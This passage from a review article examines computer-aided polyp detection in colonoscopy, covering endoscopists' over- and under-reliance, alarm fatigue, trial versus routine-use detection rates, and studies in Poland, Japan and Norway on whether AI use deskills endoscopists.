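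Participants did not miss more polyps in this experiment when they searched more narrowly, but they found nearly all the polyps unaided, so the test was too easy to reveal a loss. They also did not have to steer a camera. Syfrah, a directory of clinical trials, lists a completed study of endoscopists' gaze during live colonoscopy with CADe, but gives no results.

Other research suggests that a narrower search could lead endoscopists to find fewer polyps. The review *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* describes a study of 18 endoscopists in which those who looked more at the outer parts of the view found more polyps. In a randomised trial described in GI & Hepatology News' *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, researchers used an eye tracker to prompt endoscopists to look at the edges of the screen. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with prompts and 39.2% without,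 and the examinations took about the same time. The endoscopists knew when they were receiving prompts, so extra effort may explain part of the difference.

Neither study tested what happens when CADe fails to mark a polyp, and Troya and colleagues did not report separate results for such polyps. The closest evidence is the Nottingham mammography experiment, in which readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they used it than when they read alone. Colonoscopy may carry a similar risk, because a small polyp can pass through the view quickly. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* estimates that endoscopists may not recognise a lesion unless their gaze rests on it for at least a tenth of a second.

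### How many false alarms endoscopists see

Estimates of false alarms range from fewer than two to more than 100 per examination, largely because researchers count them differently. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh counted alert boxes on recordings and sorted them by duration. Barkun and colleagues cite research that counted activations in everyday practice. Soons, Rath and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time colorectal polyp detection using a novel computer-aided detection system (CADe)*, asked users of another system to estimate the number.

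| Source | Method of counting | False alarms per examination |
|---|---|---|
| Cherubini and Ngo Dinh | Boxes on recordings that lasted less than half a second | 106 |
| Cherubini and Ngo Dinh | Boxes on recordings that lasted two seconds or more | Fewer than 2 |
| Barkun and colleagues, citing earlier research | Activations in everyday practice, most of them brief | 26–27 |
| Soons and colleagues | Users' estimates | Fewer than 20 in 90% of examinations |

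Users' estimates probably leave out many brief boxes. In the eye-tracking experiment, participants looked at boxes lasting less than a second for only a quarter of the time the boxes were visible. They mistook healthy lining for a polyp more often in videos where false boxes lasted at least a second than in videos where false boxes were shorter.

Endoscopists are right to doubt most alert boxes. If an examination produces 27 false boxes and two correct ones, only 7% of the boxes mark a polyp. But a box can still be worth checking, because a glance takes little time and missing an adenoma may do serious harm. At two seconds each, checking all 29 boxes would take about a minute of an eight-minute withdrawal. Dismissing a box after looking at it is therefore not under-reliance, but no longer looking at the boxes probably is.

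### Ignoring alerts and switching the software off

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many false ones. It is hard to measure in colonoscopy because endoscopists don't send the polyps they dismiss to the laboratory. Most of the evidence comes from endoscopists' own accounts.

Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed Stanford endoscopists who had used GI Genius in routine practice. About 40% found the false boxes bothersome, and a similar share disliked the accompanying sound. Twelve endoscopists turned off the sound, which could have alerted them when they were looking elsewhere. In interviews, some suggested that users had wrongly dismissed boxes around real polyps.

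Some of the Canadian endoscopists interviewed by Barkun and colleagues switched off the software because of its false alarms. They lose its correct alerts, but they also avoid the distraction of false ones and the false reassurance of a screen with no alerts. Endoscopists can't easily judge how much they lose by doing this. When asked, only two of the 21 Stanford endoscopists who responded thought the software had found a clinically meaningful number of polyps that they had missed.

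### Detection rates in trials and in routine use

In randomised trials, CADe clearly increases adenoma detection on average. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a pooled analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients. The adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it, a relative increase of 21% (confidence interval 15% to 28%).

Several studies of routine use found little or no gain. At Stanford, the adenoma detection rate was 40.1% during a three-month trial of GI Genius and 41.8% without it. The unit then stopped using the software. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, Ham, Lee and colleagues (2025) summarise two pooled analyses of routine use that disagree on whether there is any gain. One found no significant improvement in polyp detection, and the other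 found an adenoma detection rate of 36.3% with computer-aided detection and 35.8% without.

The Stanford result conflicts with the trials less than it seems to. The study's odds ratio for finding an adenoma was 1.14, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.56. The pooled trial rates correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.4, which is inside that interval. The study was too small to distinguish between no benefit and the full benefit seen in the trials.

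Some routine-use studies found gains. Ham and colleagues compared 474 Korean patients examined with CADe to 474 similar patients examined without it, and found detection rates of 35.9% with CADe and 26.4% without. However, the endoscopists knew that researchers were monitoring their performance, and at least one author listed an affiliation with the software's maker. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports a gain in a large set of US health records, but the comparison was with earlier practice, so other improvements over the same period may have contributed.

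### The Veterans Health Administration trial

The largest test of routine use took place in the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former military personnel. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on this cluster-randomised study, which randomly selected the facilities that received GI Genius first. The analysis covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies before and after the devices arrived.

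| | Facilities with CADe | Control facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 42 | 97 |
| Endoscopists | 269 | 547 |
| Colonoscopies before and after | 71,594 and 35,399 | 151,792 and 75,415 |
| Adenoma detection rate before | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| Adenoma detection rate after | 54.9% | 51.1% |

The rate rose by 4.2 percentage points at facilities with CADe and fell by 0.7 points at the others, a difference of 4.9 points. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of finding an adenoma were 22% higher with CADe available (odds ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28). The devices did not measurably improve detection of other lesions or change withdrawal time.

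Endoscopists did not take more samples of harmless tissue with CADe either, which suggests that they recognised and dismissed most of the false alerts. Half of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey thought there were too many false alerts. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* interprets the sampling result as a sign that CADe did not increase false-positive alerts. But examinations without CADe have no alerts, and this measure counts only false alerts that lead an endoscopist to take a sample.

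The survey also shows that endoscopists find it hard to judge how CADe affects their own work. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that 40% of respondents noticed no effect on their detection rate and 46% thought the rate had improved slightly. An endoscopist whose rate rises from 50% to 55% finds an adenoma in one more patient out of every 20, which is easy to overlook.

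### Whether endoscopists use CADe differently outside trials

Barkun and colleagues argue that CADe is "used differently" outside trials, where endoscopists can decide how to use it, rather than failing there. Trial protocols keep the software on, whereas in everyday practice endoscopists range from responding to every alert to ignoring them all. The British trial COLO-DETECT fits this argument. It took place in 12 NHS hospitals, but the software had to stay on for at least the whole inspection phase, according to *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius*. Healio (2023) reports that the adenoma detection rate was 56.6% with the software and 48.4% without it, a gain as large as the average in the pooled trials.

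Non-use of CADe could explain part of the gap between the 4.9-point gain in the Veterans Health Administration study and the eight-point gain in the pooled trials. The study measured the effect of having CADe available and had no record of which examinations used it. About three quarters of the surveyed endoscopists said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations. If average use was 80% and the software had no effect when it was off, the gain would be roughly six points when it was on, and non-use would explain a little over a third of the gap. Average use would have to be about 60% to explain the whole gap, which is possible if the endoscopists who did not answer the survey used CADe much less than those who did.

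Apart from not using the software, endoscopists may leave it on but pay it little attention, or expose the bowel lining less carefully because they expect help. Before learning of the null result at Stanford, nearly half of the endoscopists surveyed said the software made them focus on exposing the lining better. After learning of it, those with the highest detection rates were more likely than those with the lowest to suspect that the software had led colleagues to expose the lining less carefully. These responses are opinions, not measurements of what the endoscopists did.

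Watkins and colleagues conclude that mistrust and lack of enthusiasm do not explain the Stanford result, because 72% of respondents wanted the software for all their colonoscopies. This is weak evidence against differences in how endoscopists used the software, since an endoscopist can like it and still overlook its boxes.

### Unblinded trials

Another explanation is that the trials overstate the benefit. In nearly all of them, endoscopists knew when CADe was on and may have searched harder with it or less hard without it. Some at Stanford enjoyed competing with the software to spot polyps first, and that extra effort could fade after a few months.

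Extra effort probably does not account for the whole gain. Ham and colleagues mention a double-blind trial that still found a higher adenoma detection rate with CADe than with a sham system. Several unblinded trials also found no clear benefit, which would be surprising if knowing about the software were enough to produce one. Belletrutti, Siersema and colleagues (2024) found rates of 38.4% with CADe and 37.7% without it among experienced endoscopists. Healio's *No significant difference in ADR with computer-aided detection vs. standard colonoscopy* (2023) reports 36.8% and 33.8% in German outpatients. MDedge's *AI-assisted colonoscopy doesn’t always improve adenoma detection* describes a similar lack of benefit in a community-practice trial of EndoVigilant.

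These null results also make the contrast between successful trials and disappointing practice less clear-cut. The trials differ in software, endoscopists and patients, and the 44.7% and 36.7% are averages across all of them.

### High baseline detection

Endoscopists who already find most adenomas have less to gain from CADe, an explanation the Stanford endoscopists offered for their own result. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese centres chosen for their high detection rates. The adenoma detection rate was 58.5% with CADe and 53.3% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

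Across the studies with published rates, a high baseline does not go with a small gain.

| Study | Rate without CADe | Difference with CADe, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ham and colleagues | 26.4% | +9.5 |
| German outpatient trial | 33.8% | +3.0 |
| Belletrutti and Siersema | 37.7% | +0.7 |
| Stanford | 41.8% | −1.7 |
| COLO-DETECT | 48.4% | +8.2 |
| Veterans Health Administration | 50.7% | +4.9 |
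| Hsu and colleagues | 53.3% | +5.2 |

Comparisons between studies are crude because a hospital's detection rate can be high either because its endoscopists are skilled or because its patients have many adenomas. The Veterans Health Administration study is a better test because it compared endoscopists within one health service. The gain was similar at every baseline rate, although Dominitz had expected endoscopists with low rates to benefit most. Even those who started above 65% improved. In the Korean study, the experienced endoscopists with low rates gained almost nothing (20.0% with CADe and 19.3% without). High baseline detection is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between trials and routine use.

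Separating endoscopists by experience may be a better way to look for a ceiling. In Taiwan, CADe was associated with a rise from 47.9% to 58.0% among endoscopists who had performed fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies. The published counts imply a rise from 55.4% to 58.7% among the others, which could be due to chance. However, in the much larger Veterans Health Administration study, years of experience made no difference to the gain.

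### Different patients

The benefit may also depend on who has the colonoscopy. In Taiwan, among patients who had tested positive for blood in their stool, the rate was 65.3% with CADe and 57.4% without it. Among all other patients, the rates calculated from the counts were 45.7% with CADe and 46.5% without it. A hospital that sees few patients after a positive stool test could therefore find no gain, even if its endoscopists used CADe as the Taiwanese endoscopists did. The researchers treated this comparison as exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

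Patients with an inherited risk may differ too. GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports no gain in a randomised trial of 757 patients with the syndrome at nine specialist centres. Still, patient differences cannot easily explain why COLO-DETECT succeeded, since it included people with symptoms or under surveillance as well as those from bowel cancer screening. The Veterans Health Administration patients were mostly men, but men and women there benefited about equally.

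### A trial concealed from the endoscopists

Different use and unblinded trials remain the most plausible of these explanations, and a Canadian trial led by von Renteln addresses both. The researchers reported it in a 2026 conference abstract, *Computer-Aided Adenoma Detection in Routine Colonoscopy*. They planned to randomly assign 1,596 patients to a room with or without GI Genius, according to the registration reproduced in MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Real-time Adenoma Detection and Classification During Colonoscopies*. The researchers did not tell the endoscopists that a trial was under way, and the endoscopists could leave the software off.

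Barkun and colleagues call the trial "triple-blind", which according to Syfrah means that patients, endoscopists and those assessing the outcomes were all unaware of key details. The endoscopists could see whether the room had CADe, but they did not know that anyone was comparing the rooms, so they had no reason to change their behavior for the researchers.

The registration contains no results, and Barkun and colleagues cite the abstract without giving an effect size. A clear gain would be strong evidence that CADe helps even when endoscopists are not required to use it and do not know they are being studied. Finding no gain would be harder to interpret, because either of those conditions could eliminate a benefit seen in earlier trials.

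Records of actual use would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers could not collect them openly without revealing the trial. Instead, they planned to survey endoscopists by email, without mentioning the trial, and to count the examination reports that mentioned CADe. Both methods could miss the difference between using the software and merely leaving it on, because an endoscopist who ignored every box could still report having used it.

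## Whether skills decline after working with AI

Regular work with AI may make doctors perform worse when the software is off, a decline called deskilling. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It found that experienced endoscopists in Poland detected adenomas in a smaller share of unaided colonoscopies after their centres introduced computer-aided detection (CADe). Later studies in Japan and Norway found no clear decline.

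### What deskilling is and what resembles it

Over-reliance during an aided examination is a separate problem from skill decline. An endoscopist who waits for the software to draw a box and misses an unmarked polyp may still search well the next day with the software off. Troya and colleagues recorded narrower eye movements while CADe was on, so their finding is evidence of over-reliance and at most a hint of how deskilling might begin.

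Deskilling is usually explained by lack of practice. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on clinical expertise, describes one group of explanations in which doctors' skills weaken when they hand a task to a machine, because they lose the repetition and correction that kept them good at it.

Endoscopists might also keep their skill but make less effort when the AI is absent. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people used to decision support become less motivated, focused and responsible without it. Reduced effort and lost skill would both lower unaided detection, but an endoscopist could reverse reduced effort at once by concentrating, while lost skill would take practice to recover.

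A third possibility is that doctors deliberately shift their attention, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. An endoscopist who trusts the software to spot polyps may spend less time watching every image and more time exposing the bowel lining or deciding what to do about each lesion. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong.

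Trainees who work with AI may never acquire diagnostic skills in the first place. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with the terms "never-skilling" for this problem and "mis-skilling" for learning the software's errors. Natali (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, uses "upskilling inhibition" for the loss of chances to learn from difficult cases. Studies of experienced doctors cannot measure these effects.

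### The Polish study

Four Polish centres introduced the ENDO-AID detection software in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. A processor automatically switched it on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at diagnostic colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations with the software available. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

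| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| AI-assisted, after AI arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

Across the 1,443 examinations done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after AI was introduced. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Endoscopists found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight after.

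If AI caused this fall, reduced effort on the days without it seems a more likely explanation than lack of practice. The endoscopists still performed nearly half of their examinations without AI, and the study counted only 18% fewer unaided examinations in the second period than in the first. Doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to lose a skill in three months while using it almost as often as before.

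The rate for AI-assisted examinations is also surprisingly low. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised adenoma detection by about a fifth. That gain would have raised the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the endoscopists reached only 25.3% with AI. Something apparently lowered detection whether the software was on or off. Deskilling could do this, since a less skilled endoscopist would also start from a lower level with AI, but it would have to outweigh the software's benefit within three months. The same pattern would appear if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

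### Whether AI caused the fall

No comparison centre went without AI over the same months, so the study cannot separate the software's effect from other changes that winter. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas, although the researchers did not measure this directly.

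The researchers recorded some differences between the patients in the two periods. In the second period, more of the unaided patients were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%) and more had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues point out that both differences should have raised the detection rate. The patients were also younger, which should have lowered it. The published figures imply that the share aged 60 or over fell from about 55% to just under 50%. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of the older patients and 14.8% of the younger ones, so the change in age would account for a fall of only about one percentage point.

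Adjusting for the recorded differences barely changed the odds ratio, so the main concern is unrecorded differences. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains, and notes that it is unclear from the paper whether patients were randomly selected for unaided examinations after the software was introduced.

The study also has no data on how long endoscopists took to withdraw the camera. If they withdrew it faster in the second period, they would have found fewer adenomas. Busier schedules could explain such a drop without AI. But if endoscopists hurried because they had got used to the software's help, the shorter time would be part of the harm done by AI.

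Budzyń and colleagues chose short periods so that endoscopists' skills would have little time to change for other reasons. This protects against slow trends but not against seasonal effects or a sudden change such as the end of screening. Three months is also too short to show whether a decline would last. Sánchez calls the finding a "signal", his term for evidence from a single study or a design open to confounding.

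Adenoma detection fell unevenly across the four centres. By the published counts, the rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre, which accounts for about half of the total shortfall, and hardly changed at another (21.7% to 20.9%). UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* interprets this pattern as the best performers declining the most. Budzyń and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as another explanation, since a centre whose rate was unusually high by chance in the autumn would tend to do worse in the winter anyway. That could explain why some centres fell further than others, but it would explain the average fall only if the four centres' combined rate had also been high by chance in the first period.

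The number of adenomas found per patient slightly favours a change in the patients over a decline in skill. If endoscopists had started to overlook more adenomas, they should usually have found fewer in patients who had several. But among patients with at least one detected adenoma, the average number found was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. A drop in the number of patients with adenomas would leave this average unchanged. The evidence is weak, though, because the margin of error is wide enough to allow for a modest decline in the average.

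### The letters and the reply

The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. Levartovsky and Kopylov argued that the study might understate the decline because its detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, which CADe does little to help endoscopists find. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the decline could be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, but said that trials would have to test this. They gave a similar answer to Kyle Lam, who had raised the possible effect on less experienced endoscopists.

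Van de Sande and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that the study by Budzyń and colleagues shows skill reallocation "is already happening". The study did not measure how well endoscopists exposed the bowel lining or where else they directed their attention. A useful shift of attention should have improved something, but none of the published measures improved. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI, which would make sense if the decline came from lost skill or reduced effort, but would not help if it came from a change in patients.

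The authors suggest that using CADe for some patients in a randomised trial may make endoscopists worse at the unaided examinations that serve as the comparison. On the Polish figures, a trial that began after the software arrived would have compared 25.3% with 22.4% and reported a gain of 2.9 percentage points, although both rates were below the original 28.4%.

Deskilled control groups may have inflated the gain from CADe in some trials, but Zhou objects that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the endoscopists in those groups had used AI. In the Veterans Health Administration study, the control facilities had not received the devices, so deskilling cannot explain why detection improved more at the facilities with CADe. Detection at the CADe facilities also rose above its earlier rate, whereas in Poland it fell.

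### Three years of follow-up in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had CADe, so the endoscopists kept alternating between aided and unaided work, as in Poland. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

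They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running score that shows whether results are getting better or worse. In a simple version with a target of 25%, the score rises by 0.75 after each examination that finds an adenoma and falls by 0.25 after each one that doesn't. Over time, the score stays level for an endoscopist who exactly meets the target and rises for one who does better.

In unaided examinations, detection rates rose faster over time among endoscopists who had started with a rate of at least 25%. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. The first result is more persuasive because regression to the mean should have lowered the high detectors' rates. It should also have raised the low detectors' rates, which could have offset a small decline in their skill.

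Every endoscopist in the study used CADe at some point. Over three years, endoscopists may improve through ordinary experience, which could conceal some harm from the software. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study "the first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, but this claim is too strong for the study's design. The editorial itself mentions that the study took place at a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software on the research team.

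Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that in the same data, endoscopists had found more cancers, large adenomas and adenomas with severely abnormal cells in the group without CADe. Henry and East suggest that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial lesions, causing them to miss dangerous ones. This would be a harm during aided examinations rather than deskilling, but it would undermine the reassuring reading of the study.

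In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers confirmed rates of 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it for severely abnormal adenomas, and 1.8% without it and 0.7% with it for cancers. The difference looks smaller in the lesion counts they also gave, which were 79 severely abnormal adenomas without CADe and 72 with it, in groups of equal size. The 79 would be 3.4% of the patients, not 4.6%, so the published percentages are probably shares of the lesions found. CADe helps endoscopists find more small lesions, so it would lower those shares even if they found just as many dangerous ones.

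Endoscopists found 31 cancers without CADe and 16 with it, a difference that is harder to dismiss. But the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and an experienced endoscopist is unlikely to overlook a growth that size because of a box elsewhere on the screen. The Japanese researchers think the two groups of patients differed in ways that the matching missed. That is plausible, but it would also weaken their own comparison of the groups.

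### Removing the software in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how endoscopists perform after losing access to CADe in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the CADe system GI Genius, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

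| Endoscopists | Before | With CADe | After removal | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the software, but neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues report neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

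The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% among the inexperienced endoscopists mostly reflects a change in who performed the examinations. Three of the seven had started with below-average rates and performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, so the others counted for more in the final figure. The odds ratio adjusts for this and is close to 1. It does not adjust for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps of this size more common and could have hidden a decline. The endoscopists had also gained more than a year of ordinary experience by then, which could have hidden a decline too.

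Pedersen and colleagues also report that three of the experienced endoscopists had a lower rate at the end and three had a higher one. These counts are weak evidence of individual change, because with 100 examinations in each phase, chance can easily move one person's rate by 12 percentage points.

### Which declines the Norwegian result leaves possible

The lack of a significant change among the experienced endoscopists does not show that their rate stayed the same. Their starting rate was 28.3%, which corresponds to odds of 0.395. Multiplying these odds by 0.76, the lower end of the interval, gives 0.300, or a rate of 23.1%. The upper end, 1.12, gives a rate of 30.7%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

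The Polish estimate of 0.69 is just below the Norwegian interval, but its own interval (0.53 to 0.89) overlaps the Norwegian one from 0.76 to 0.89. A decline from 28.3% to between 23% and 26% would be compatible with both studies. The difference between the two odds ratios is also only borderline significant in a simple test, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

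The studies did not measure the same thing, either.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Timing of unaided examinations | On days without AI, while AI was in use | In rooms without AI, while AI was in use | After removal of AI |
| Period with AI available | About 3 months | 3 years | Varied by endoscopist |
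| Measure | Any adenoma or cancer | Any adenoma, tracked over time | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Sessile serrated lesions | Left out | Left out | Included if 5 mm or more |

The adenoma detection rate includes patients whose only adenoma is 2 mm across, whereas the Norwegian measure excludes them. Most polyps are tiny, so endoscopists could miss more of the smallest adenomas without changing the Norwegian figure. The Polish data are consistent with this possibility, since the number of advanced adenomas held steady. The Norwegian measure has the advantage of including serrated lesions, but it depends on size estimates that vary between endoscopists.

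Timing may matter too. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling could be temporary and fade once the software is gone, which would explain why they did not see it. The experienced endoscopists' examinations in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after their examinations with CADe, enough time for old habits to return. But timing cannot explain the Japanese result, because endoscopists there were still using CADe in other rooms when they performed their unaided examinations.

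The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also have depended little on CADe. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some disliked it too much to use it well. In the Canadian interviews by Barkun and colleagues, most late-career endoscopists ignored CADe or turned it off. Doctors who never depended on it would have no reason to search less carefully without it. The Norwegian study is therefore a better test of what happens when a clinic installs and removes CADe than of what happens to doctors who rely on it.

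### Endoscopists who train with AI

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had used CADe during their initial training with three who had not, using each person's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. The CADe-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other group, and also found more sessile lesions (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

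This is the opposite of never-skilling, and the researchers suggest that frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The result is weaker than it looks, because the study included 6,000 patients but compared only two groups of three trainees. In earlier research cited in the paper, trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one talented trainee could produce most of the gap between the groups. The trainees also weren't randomly assigned to train with the software.

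### A study that would settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works for periods with and without AI, in random order. The drawback is that deskilling carries over from one period to the next, so endoscopists who started with AI could still be affected during their unaided period. Randomising endoscopists, or whole clinics, to start using CADe now or a year later would avoid this problem. The group still waiting would show any change due to the season, the patients or ordinary experience.

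Researchers would measure both groups' unaided performance before the study, at regular intervals during the year, and for several months after removing the software from some of the clinics. The measurements during the year would take place on days when the software was off for everyone, and researchers would randomly assign patients to those days. If performance declined only while endoscopists were alternating between aided and unaided work, that would point to reduced effort. A decline that persisted after the software was removed would be better evidence of lost skill.

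Additional measurements would help separate these explanations. A second endoscopist could immediately re-examine a sample of patients to measure the share of adenomas the first one missed, which doesn't depend on how many the patients had. The endoscopists could also take a recorded video test at each stage, with a reward for finding every polyp. Someone who does as well as before on the test but finds fewer polyps in the clinic has kept the skill but is not using it fully. Withdrawal times and ratings of how well endoscopists exposed the lining would show whether they had shifted their attention to something useful. A log of when the software was on, with eye tracking where possible, would help identify who relied on it.

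To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 25%, the study would need about 3,400 unaided examinations in each group, more than twice as many as in the whole Polish study. This calculation treats examinations as independent. The real number would be higher because endoscopists differ so much, and recruiting more of them would help more than adding examinations by the same 13 or 19 people.

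## What misplaced reliance means for patients and for responsibility

Misplaced reliance harms a patient only if it changes what the doctor does, for example by leading them to leave a growth in place, call a healthy person back or choose the wrong date for the next examination. Over-reliance and under-reliance can cause the same harm. An adenoma stays in the bowel whether the endoscopist accepts a wrong "non-adenoma" label or rejects a correct "adenoma" label.

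| Result for the patient | Over-reliance that can cause it | Under-reliance that can cause it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma left in place | Accepting a wrong "non-adenoma" label, or trusting a screen without boxes | Rejecting a correct "adenoma" label, or ignoring a correct box | A small risk of cancer until someone removes it |
| Cancer missed on a scan | Passing over an area the software did not mark | Dismissing a correct mark | Later treatment of a more advanced cancer |
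| Needless removal | Accepting a wrong "adenoma" label | Rejecting a correct "non-adenoma" label | A small risk of bleeding or perforation |
| Needless recall | Acting on a false mark | Disregarding a correct low score | Worry and further tests |
| Wrong follow-up date | Using a wrong label instead of a laboratory report | Overruling a correct label when there is no laboratory report | An unnecessary colonoscopy, or too long a wait |

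Current practice limits the harm from wrong CADx labels, because endoscopists usually send every polyp to the laboratory. A wrong label matters much more if the endoscopist leaves the polyp in place, or removes it and discards it without laboratory examination ("resect and discard"). There is no such safeguard when both CADe and the endoscopist miss a polyp, because it never reaches the laboratory.

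Both strategies could save a lot of work. Lagström and colleagues cite an estimate that endoscopists must remove more than 2,000 polyps of 5 mm or less to prevent one bowel cancer. Under European standards, endoscopists may leave such polyps in the lower bowel if optical diagnosis has a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80%. For resect and discard, both must be at least 80%. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy instead asks that software used to decide which polyps to leave have a negative predictive value of at least 90%. That standard allows up to one in ten of the polyps that the software classifies as harmless to be an adenoma.

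Discarding larger polyps without laboratory analysis leads to more wrong follow-up dates. When endoscopists' AI-assisted diagnoses replaced laboratory reports for polyps up to 3 mm, follow-up dates for patients in Montreal matched those based on laboratory reports 94.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 85.9% when the limit was 10 mm, because larger polyps more often contain advanced or serrated tissue.

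### An example with 1,000 patients

The harm from wrong labels depends on how often the software is wrong and how often doctors follow it. In an invented example, 1,000 patients each have one tiny polyp in the lower bowel, and the endoscopist leaves it in place if it seems harmless. Of these polyps, 300 are adenomas. The endoscopist working alone would recognise 80% of the adenomas and leave the other 60 in place.

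The example assumes that the software's errors are unrelated to the endoscopist's. It also assumes that when the two disagree, the endoscopist is equally likely to follow the software whether it is right or wrong.

| Software's sensitivity | Disagreements in which the endoscopist follows it | Adenomas left because of a wrong label | Adenomas removed because of a correct label | Total adenomas left |
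|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | – | – | – | 60 |
| 90% | One third | 8 | 18 | 50 |
| 90% | Two thirds | 16 | 36 | 40 |
| 70% | One third | 24 | 14 | 70 |
| 70% | Two thirds | 48 | 28 | 80 |

Software with a sensitivity of 90% mislabels 30 of the 300 adenomas. The endoscopist would have recognised 24 of those alone, but misdiagnoses eight of the 24 if they follow the software in a third of disagreements.

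Following the software twice as often doubles the number of adenomas left in place because of wrong labels, and tripling the software's error rate triples it. But the total number left in place falls when endoscopists follow the better software more often and rises when they do so with the worse software. Knowing only that endoscopists accepted two thirds of wrong labels is therefore not enough to tell whether patients were better or worse off. The lower sensitivity is plausible, since software used in routine practice in Montreal recognised only 76.1% of tiny adenomas.

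Few of these adenomas would become cancer. If removing 2,000 tiny polyps prevents one cancer, and the 30% that are adenomas carry all the risk, about one in 600 adenomas left in place would become cancer. The eight adenomas left because of wrong labels would then cause about one cancer per 75,000 patients, and the 48 in the last row about one per 12,500. Later examinations could lower these figures by finding some of the adenomas in time.

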